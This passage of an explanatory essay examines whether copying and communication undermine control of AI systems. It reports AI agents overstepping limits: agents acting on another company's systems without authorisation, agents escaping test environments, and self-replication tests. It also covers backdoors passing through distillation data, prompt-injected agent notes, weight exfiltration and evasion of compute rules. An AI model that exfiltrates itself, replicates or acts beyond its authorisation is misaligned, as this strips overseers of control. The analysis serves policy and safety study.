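The student was worse than its teacher in all three of these results, two of which used the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. But the second experiment shows that a backdoor can pass to a student through data that contains neither the backdoor's trigger nor the behaviour it sets off.

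Developers increasingly train new models on text from older models of the same family. They can't keep an older model's traits out of a new one just by reading the text and deleting anything suspicious. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that one model's liking for dolphins passed to another through paraphrases of ordinary sentences, and did so just as well when the sentences expressed a dislike of dolphins. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes three chains in which each model was trained on filtered text from the one before. All three still showed the original trait in the tenth generation.

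Developers have better options than reading the text. They can record which model produced each piece of training data and test that model for unwanted traits. They can also use training data from a less closely related model, which should weaken the effect. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that detects and blocks these transfers without making the student worse at its task. The researchers tested it on traits they had planted in a fairly small model, which is an easier test than an unknown trait in a large model.

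### How people teach

People have nothing like the 80-second copy. Trainee drivers of London's black cabs have to memorize about 25,000 streets, which usually takes three or four years. In one study of 79 trainees, only about half qualified. Any satellite navigation system can load the same map in a few minutes.

Much of what an expert knows is also hard to put into words. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. He found that no one had succeeded using only published instructions. The successful groups had all been in contact with people who had already built one, through visits, phone calls or staff who changed jobs. Some of those people didn't know which details of their own lasers mattered, so they couldn't have written those details down.

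A model's weights also hold this kind of knowledge, and copying the weights transfers it without anyone having to describe it. If a model has learned to recognise a failing machine from its sound, its copy can do so too, even if no engineer can say which features of the sound it uses. The disadvantage is that people also copy whatever else the model has learned, without checking it. When a teacher has to explain something, both teacher and pupil have a chance to notice that part of it makes no sense.

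People make up for slow teaching by learning a lot from little data. A child usually hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much text. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the child also sees, touches and tries things out, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. Still, if a company has only 30 examples of a rare fault, a new employee may learn more from them than a model does from fine-tuning.

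Pupils also correct their teachers. Until the 1980s, doctors learned that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Barry Marshall, a doctor in training, and the pathologist Robin Warren argued that a bacterium caused most ulcers, and Marshall drank a culture of it to help prove it. Other doctors took years to be convinced, but medical students now learn the bacterial explanation.

An exact copy of a model has the same errors as the original. Distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher model, even penalises the student for giving a right answer where the teacher gives a wrong one. Models can surpass their teachers if developers also train them by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics. When a program can't check the answer, as with the cause of a disease, someone still has to do the experiment.

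### What a model keeps from use

A new employee remembers on Tuesday what a customer said on Monday. The main chatbots' weights don't change with use, so the only information a model keeps from a conversation is what its software stores as text.

Models can learn a lot this way within one conversation, as one did from the worked examples in Fu and colleagues' experiment. But the improvement lasts only while the examples are in the prompt.

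Many chatbots and agents write notes to keep information for longer. Suppose a user tells an agent that one supplier sends its invoices in Swiss francs. The agent saves a sentence about this, and the software adds it to the prompt the next time the user asks about invoices. The agent could also write a skill for handling foreign invoices, and other agents in the company could use it within seconds, without any training.

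Notes are a poor substitute for what an experienced employee picks up. A thousand notes of 50 tokens each come to 50,000 tokens, which the model would have to process again in every conversation. Software therefore selects the notes that look relevant, and it may leave out an important one. Notes also work badly for skills that are hard to describe, which are also the hardest for people to teach. A developer has to retrain the model to build in those skills, and some now do this very often. In 2025 the company behind Cursor, a coding program, said it was updating its code-completion model several times a day, based on which suggestions users accepted.

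Notes are easier to supervise than changed weights. Anyone with access can read them and correct a false one, and deleting them all returns the model to its earlier behavior. But a false note can spread quickly. If an agent reads an instruction on a web page to send all invoices to a new address and saves it as a lesson, every agent that shares its notes may follow it until someone notices.

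## Do copying and communication defeat limits on AI systems?

A company can delete a false note from its agents' shared memory in seconds, but stopping an AI system that has done harm is harder because someone first has to decide what counts as the system. A limit could apply to the weights, one instance, an agent with its tools, or a group of agents that work together.

### Which AI did it?

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a case set in 2030. A householder lets an AI agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of small, free models, which use an outside mapping service. The connection improves. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the small models no longer exist, and nobody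 admits to owning the instance that approved the connection.

It isn't clear whether the first agent and its copies are one AI or 18. The answer affects who is responsible and what "switching it off" would mean.

| What people stop | What switching it off means | What keeps running | Who is easiest to hold responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | The developer stops offering the model to everyone, including millions of people with no part in the case. | Any copies that other people hold | The developer |
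| One instance | An operator ends one running copy. | The other 17, and any new copy that someone starts from the same weights | The user who gave it the task |
| An agent with its tools | The householder removes its access to the router. | The model, which can still answer questions but can't change the network | The company that connected the model to the router |
| The whole group | Several companies each stop their own part at about the same time. | Any member that nobody has identified | Nobody, unless records show which member did what |

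Arbel and colleagues argue that the law will need to identify both the human responsible for an AI's action ("thin" identity) and the AI that acted ("thick" identity). Here an AI means a lasting unit with consistent goals of its own. If a shop worker attacks a customer, a court can punish the worker as well as the shop, because the worker knew about the plan and the shop may not have. The owners of AI agents can't check every decision either, so Arbel and colleagues want penalties that would make the agents themselves avoid harm. But an AI's goals aren't tied to one body, model or instance, and a penalty has no deterrent effect if it falls on the wrong copy.

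The legal scholar Jack Balkin thought the law only had to decide how to divide rights and duties among people. Existing rules mostly take this approach. In a commentary on liability, Srinivasan (2026) describes California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan points out that such rules assume a chain of one developer, one company that deploys the system and one user. The network case has at least three developers. AB 316 would prevent all of them from using this defence, but it wouldn't settle which one should pay.

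Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the A-corp, owned by people and run by AI agents. An A-corp could make a contract or a payment only with its own digital certificate, so officials could trace each action to the owners. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) explains that a court could also confiscate the A-corp's assets, especially its computing power, which agents need to pursue any goal. The agents in charge would therefore share control only with agents that had the same goals. A-corps whose agents chose badly would run out of money, and each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent that a fine could deter.

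This would do little about an agent running on stolen computing power, which would have no certificate and no assets. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough, and suggest that governments enforce the scheme where they control something agents need, such as computing power. The proposal also relies on selection to favour the groups that are best at keeping resources, which is the same process Ellen and Millidge fear.

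### Keeping a terabyte inside the building

A developer can switch off a model for everyone only if nobody else has the weights. The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts about how to prevent the theft of weights. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but someone who stole a model like it could run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens, without any of the developer's restrictions.

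RAND defines five levels of security. According to the talk *Security*, a developer at the first level can keep out amateurs, one at the third can resist organised criminals or its own staff, and one at the fifth can withstand a government that has made it a priority target.

The size of the file helps the defender. The largest models take up terabytes, which, as RAND notes, makes copying them easier to detect or prevent. Suppose a developer limits how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights:

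time to copy = size ÷ permitted rate

At a permitted rate of one million bits per second, a terabyte that a fast link could send in 80 seconds takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8 × 10⁶ seconds

or about 93 days. In that time, the developer may notice the theft or replace the model. Rounding the weights from 8 bits to 4 would cut the time to about 46 days, and a thief could avoid the limit altogether by carrying out a disk.

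A popular service can't use such a low limit for all its traffic. A chat reply of 627 tokens is about 2,500 bytes, so a service that sends a billion of them a day sends 2.5 terabytes of text. A thief who could hide stolen data in 1% of that traffic would have the whole terabyte in 40 days. The developer therefore has to restrict what leaves the servers as well as how much. RAND points out that most programs that use a model never need to read its weights. They can send a question and get text back through an interface that makes copying the weights difficult.

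Ideas are harder to contain than model weights because they are small. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers techniques for improving models, which are spread across code, documents and people's memories. An employee can pass on some of these techniques in a short conversation. The slowness of human speech therefore protects weights much better than it protects the knowledge of how to make them.

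Stored weights therefore partly support the view that AI is easier to control than people. They are large and kept in a known place, so their owner can guard them. But this control depends on the owner's security, and a single leak can be impossible to reverse. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly.

### Weights that anyone can download

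Some developers publish their weights. RAND notes that there is then no point in guarding any particular copy. A developer can remove the file from its website, but it can't delete the copies on other people's disks and may not know who has them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, writes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that users of a released model can cheaply remove its training to refuse harmful requests and turn off any separate program that monitors it. AISI adds that if someone discovers a new way to misuse the model, the developer can't repair users' copies because it doesn't host them.

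The best open-weight models are also not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they had trailed by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general ability, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The lag also varies by skill, and in October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

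If these lags continue, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model in January may be available to download in May, or in July or August if it involves hacking. People can use this period, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", to repair vulnerable software and prepare in other ways. A few months is enough to fix a known fault in a web browser, but hospitals and power companies often take years to replace old equipment.

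The evidence on released weights favours Hinton's account of digital knowledge as immortal. A government could forbid new releases, which might lengthen the gap for later models, but it couldn't recall models already released. Limits would have to apply to what people do with those models, or to the chips needed to run them in large numbers.

### Copying without permission

So far, people have done the copying. An AI agent might also copy itself without permission, which is the first step in Millidge's account of agents that evolve. AISI tests for this with RepliBench, a set of tasks covering four parts of the process: getting the weights, getting computing power, starting a copy on it and keeping that copy running.

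The best model from early 2023 succeeded in less than 5% of attempts at 11 of these tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded in more than 60%. The strongest models did best at simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worse at starting a copy and keeping access to the machine.

A 60% average over separate tasks doesn't mean a 60% chance of escaping. If each of the four parts had a 60% chance of success and a failure at any of them ended the attempt, the chance of completing all four would be

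0.6⁴ ≈ 13%

The tests also took place in a closed environment, with simulated versions of some banks and cloud companies. A real attempt would have to avoid detection throughout. AISI judged that these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself spontaneously. According to AISI's account of RepliBench, a model that fails the component tasks probably can't replicate, but passing all of them wouldn't prove that it can, so the tests provide less reassurance as scores rise. Models have become much more capable since summer 2025, so the 60% figure is probably out of date.

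Even a successful copy wouldn't necessarily lead to many more. As with a disease, the outcome depends on how many successors each copy leaves before someone stops it:

successors per copy = new copies made per day × days before someone stops it

Suppose that, on average, each copy makes a new one every ten days, and people find and stop each copy after seven days. Each copy then makes 0.7 new ones, so an outbreak that starts with one copy ends after about 1 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or 3.3, copies in total. If people took 14 days, each copy would make 1.4 new ones, and the number of copies would grow until they ran out of machines or people responded faster.

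Control therefore depends on more than how easily a file can be copied. An unauthorised copy of a large model needs expensive chips, whose owners pay for the electricity and may notice someone else using them. It must also get its weights past the limits on outgoing data, unless the weights are already public. The evidence from the 2025 tests still favoured the view that copies are controllable, but the rise from 5% to 60% in about two years supports Millidge's warning about the future. That rise is much less relevant to Ellen's substrate-needs convergence, which requires machinery that also makes its own chips.

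### Acting on other people's systems

An agent can affect other machines by sending them requests, without copying itself to them. In July 2026 agents at OpenAI acted on another company's systems without authorisation, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the main model involved was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Laws that apply only when a developer puts a model on the market would therefore have applied too late. OpenAI investigated why its safeguards had failed and hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to help it identify changes to its technology, policies and procedures. It also let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examine the agents' behaviour at its offices for a total of six days.

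Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported in September that, with current systems, laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments. Researchers said that better security controls alone won't prevent escapes as agents become more capable.

Running more agents makes restrictions harder to maintain. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 agents, and each has a one in 10,000 chance per day of finding a gap in the restrictions. The chance that at least one finds a gap is about 10% on the first day and 95% over 30 days. If the agents can exchange messages freely, one that finds a gap can tell the others how to use it. A laboratory can lower the risk by running fewer agents, separating them or allowing them to contact only a short list of addresses. But each of these measures makes the agents less useful for ordinary work, and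 a service on the approved list may be able to reach other systems.

This incident is the strongest evidence so far against the view that AI is easier to control. The developer owned the weights, could set every rule and could read the agents' records, yet the limits failed. The incident fits Millidge's fear of many weakly supervised agents better than Ellen's argument, since people still supplied all the hardware. But the agents were easier to deal with than a human conspiracy in one way, because OpenAI and the outside researchers could study afterwards what the agents had done, whereas the police usually have to rely on the few messages that conspirators leave behind.

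### Training over many sites

Rules based on computing power are meant to catch dangerous models before anyone runs them. They are easiest to enforce when training requires one huge data centre. Low-communication training reduces that need by letting distant sites train the same model over ordinary internet connections.

Could a developer use it to escape the rules? Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute built a computer model to find out, described by Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*. He considered sites small enough to stay below the size at which a proposed treaty would require their owners to register them. He then estimated what it would cost to exceed three limits on training:

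| Rule | Training operations | Rough cost of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed international treaty | 10²⁴ | under $2 million |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | tens of millions of dollars |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | nearly $4 billion |

The treaty would ban training above its limit, whereas the European and Californian laws allow it but impose duties on the developer. At the European limit, spreading training across several sites costs about three times as much as using one data centre. Beyond that, the cost rises steeply because copies trained separately diverge and each additional site contributes less. A hundredfold increase in operations, from the treaty's limit to California's, makes the hardware more than 2,000 times as expensive.

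The resulting model would also be worse than its number of operations suggests. Small sites have little memory, so they would have to train a fairly small model on far more text than is efficient. By Rahman's estimate, the run that reached California's limit would produce a model about as good as one from an efficient run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations in a single data centre. If all of Colossus 2 trained one model for 90 days, it could do more than 160 times that many operations. These figures cast doubt on Rahman's conclusion that distributed runs could match today's leading models. They give much stronger support to his narrower claim that a developer could exceed the legal limits without a large cluster.

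Even the narrower claim involves a lot of extrapolation. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used about half of the operations the treaty would allow. Rahman bases his efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, but his largest cases have up to 250 times as many. He also assumes that the developer has enough fresh text and that every site finishes on time. He still thinks the thresholds are within reach, but he considers the exact figures very uncertain above 10²⁶ operations.

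Time limits such a developer too. A long run makes no sense if a later one with better chips, better algorithms and more money would overtake it. Rahman uses the rule

longest sensible run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of software + growth rate of spending)

At current rates, the three add up to about 2.7 a year, so a run of about four and a half months makes sense. Under a treaty that slowed all three, the total might fall to 0.5, and a run of two years would make sense. Slower progress would give a secret project more time, but also give more people a chance to report it. If the chance of a report were 5% a month, the authorities would hear about a six-month project 26% of the time and a two-year project 71% of the time.

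Developers could also divide their work between several cloud companies, so that each sees only a small job. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting up bank deposits to avoid a reporting limit. It would be hard to detect unless the companies shared customer information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that training among volunteers who connect directly to one another can't be shut down from a single point. It also cites a critic, Mueller, who thinks governing AI computing would require total control of all distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best.

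Mueller's objection applies less to rules that count specialised chips. Distributed training is inefficient, so it needs more chips than a normal run, and a register of who owns each chip would make that training harder to hide. Rahman recommends combining a register with inspections, ordinary intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers, and he thinks limits on the memory of unregistered clusters would also help. He doesn't expect monitoring internet traffic to help much.

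Distributed training thus undermines the argument that AI is easier to control because large buildings are easy to spot. The case for tracking chips mostly still holds, at least while a few companies make them all. Distributed training also supports Ellen's remark that machinery has no natural adult size, since a system spread over hundreds of ordinary buildings has no obvious boundary for an inspector to find.

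### Flaws that every copy shares

Suppose a certain kind of fake invoice fools 1% of accountants, and a criminal sends it to all 100 accountants at a company. On average one of them pays it, and it is almost impossible that all 100 will. Now suppose the company uses 100 instances of one model instead, and each type of fake invoice has a 1% chance of exploiting a flaw in the weights. The average loss is the same, but 99 out of 100 types of invoice fool no instance, and the remaining type may fool them all, which could ruin a company that could easily afford one false payment.

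Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Set of questions | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if they guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

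Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had different makers and designs. Some of this agreement is probably harmless, because people also choose wrong answers that look plausible. The comparison with random guessing therefore overstates how unusual the models are.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) offers a comparison with people. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If n forecasters are equally good and each pair has a correlation of r, their average is worth as much as that of

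n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. Adding more forecasters can never bring the total above 1 ÷ r, which is 1.3 for the models and 5 for the people. The human figures come from other research, though, and events that nobody could have foreseen raise the correlation for any group.

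Voting doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but majority voting doesn't identify which one.

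Shared errors matter for control because developers increasingly use one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging weaker models overrated them, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was larger for models from the judge's own company. A monitor might miss an agent's dangerous mistakes in the same way. Results on exam questions are only indirect evidence of this, since a monitor often has to recognise a forbidden action rather than know an obscure fact.

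The same researchers simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if the firms' choices had been unrelated. Some of those rejected may have been unsuitable, since every firm had the same job description. But an applicant whom the models misjudged would have had few other places to try.

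A developer who finds the flaw behind the fake invoices can correct all 100 identical copies at once, while a company with 100 accountants has to train each of them, and some may forget. A bad correction spreads just as fast, so careful developers update a small share of the copies first, though a fault that appears only in rare situations could still get through.

If a developer runs the copies of a model, it can correct a flaw in all of them at once. This supports the view that AI is easier to control, as long as the developer discovers the flaw in time. Downloaded models have the same flaws as the original, but each owner has to hear about the correction and choose to install it. Copies share errors, whereas people differ enough to notice one another's mistakes, an advantage that none of the four views emphasises.
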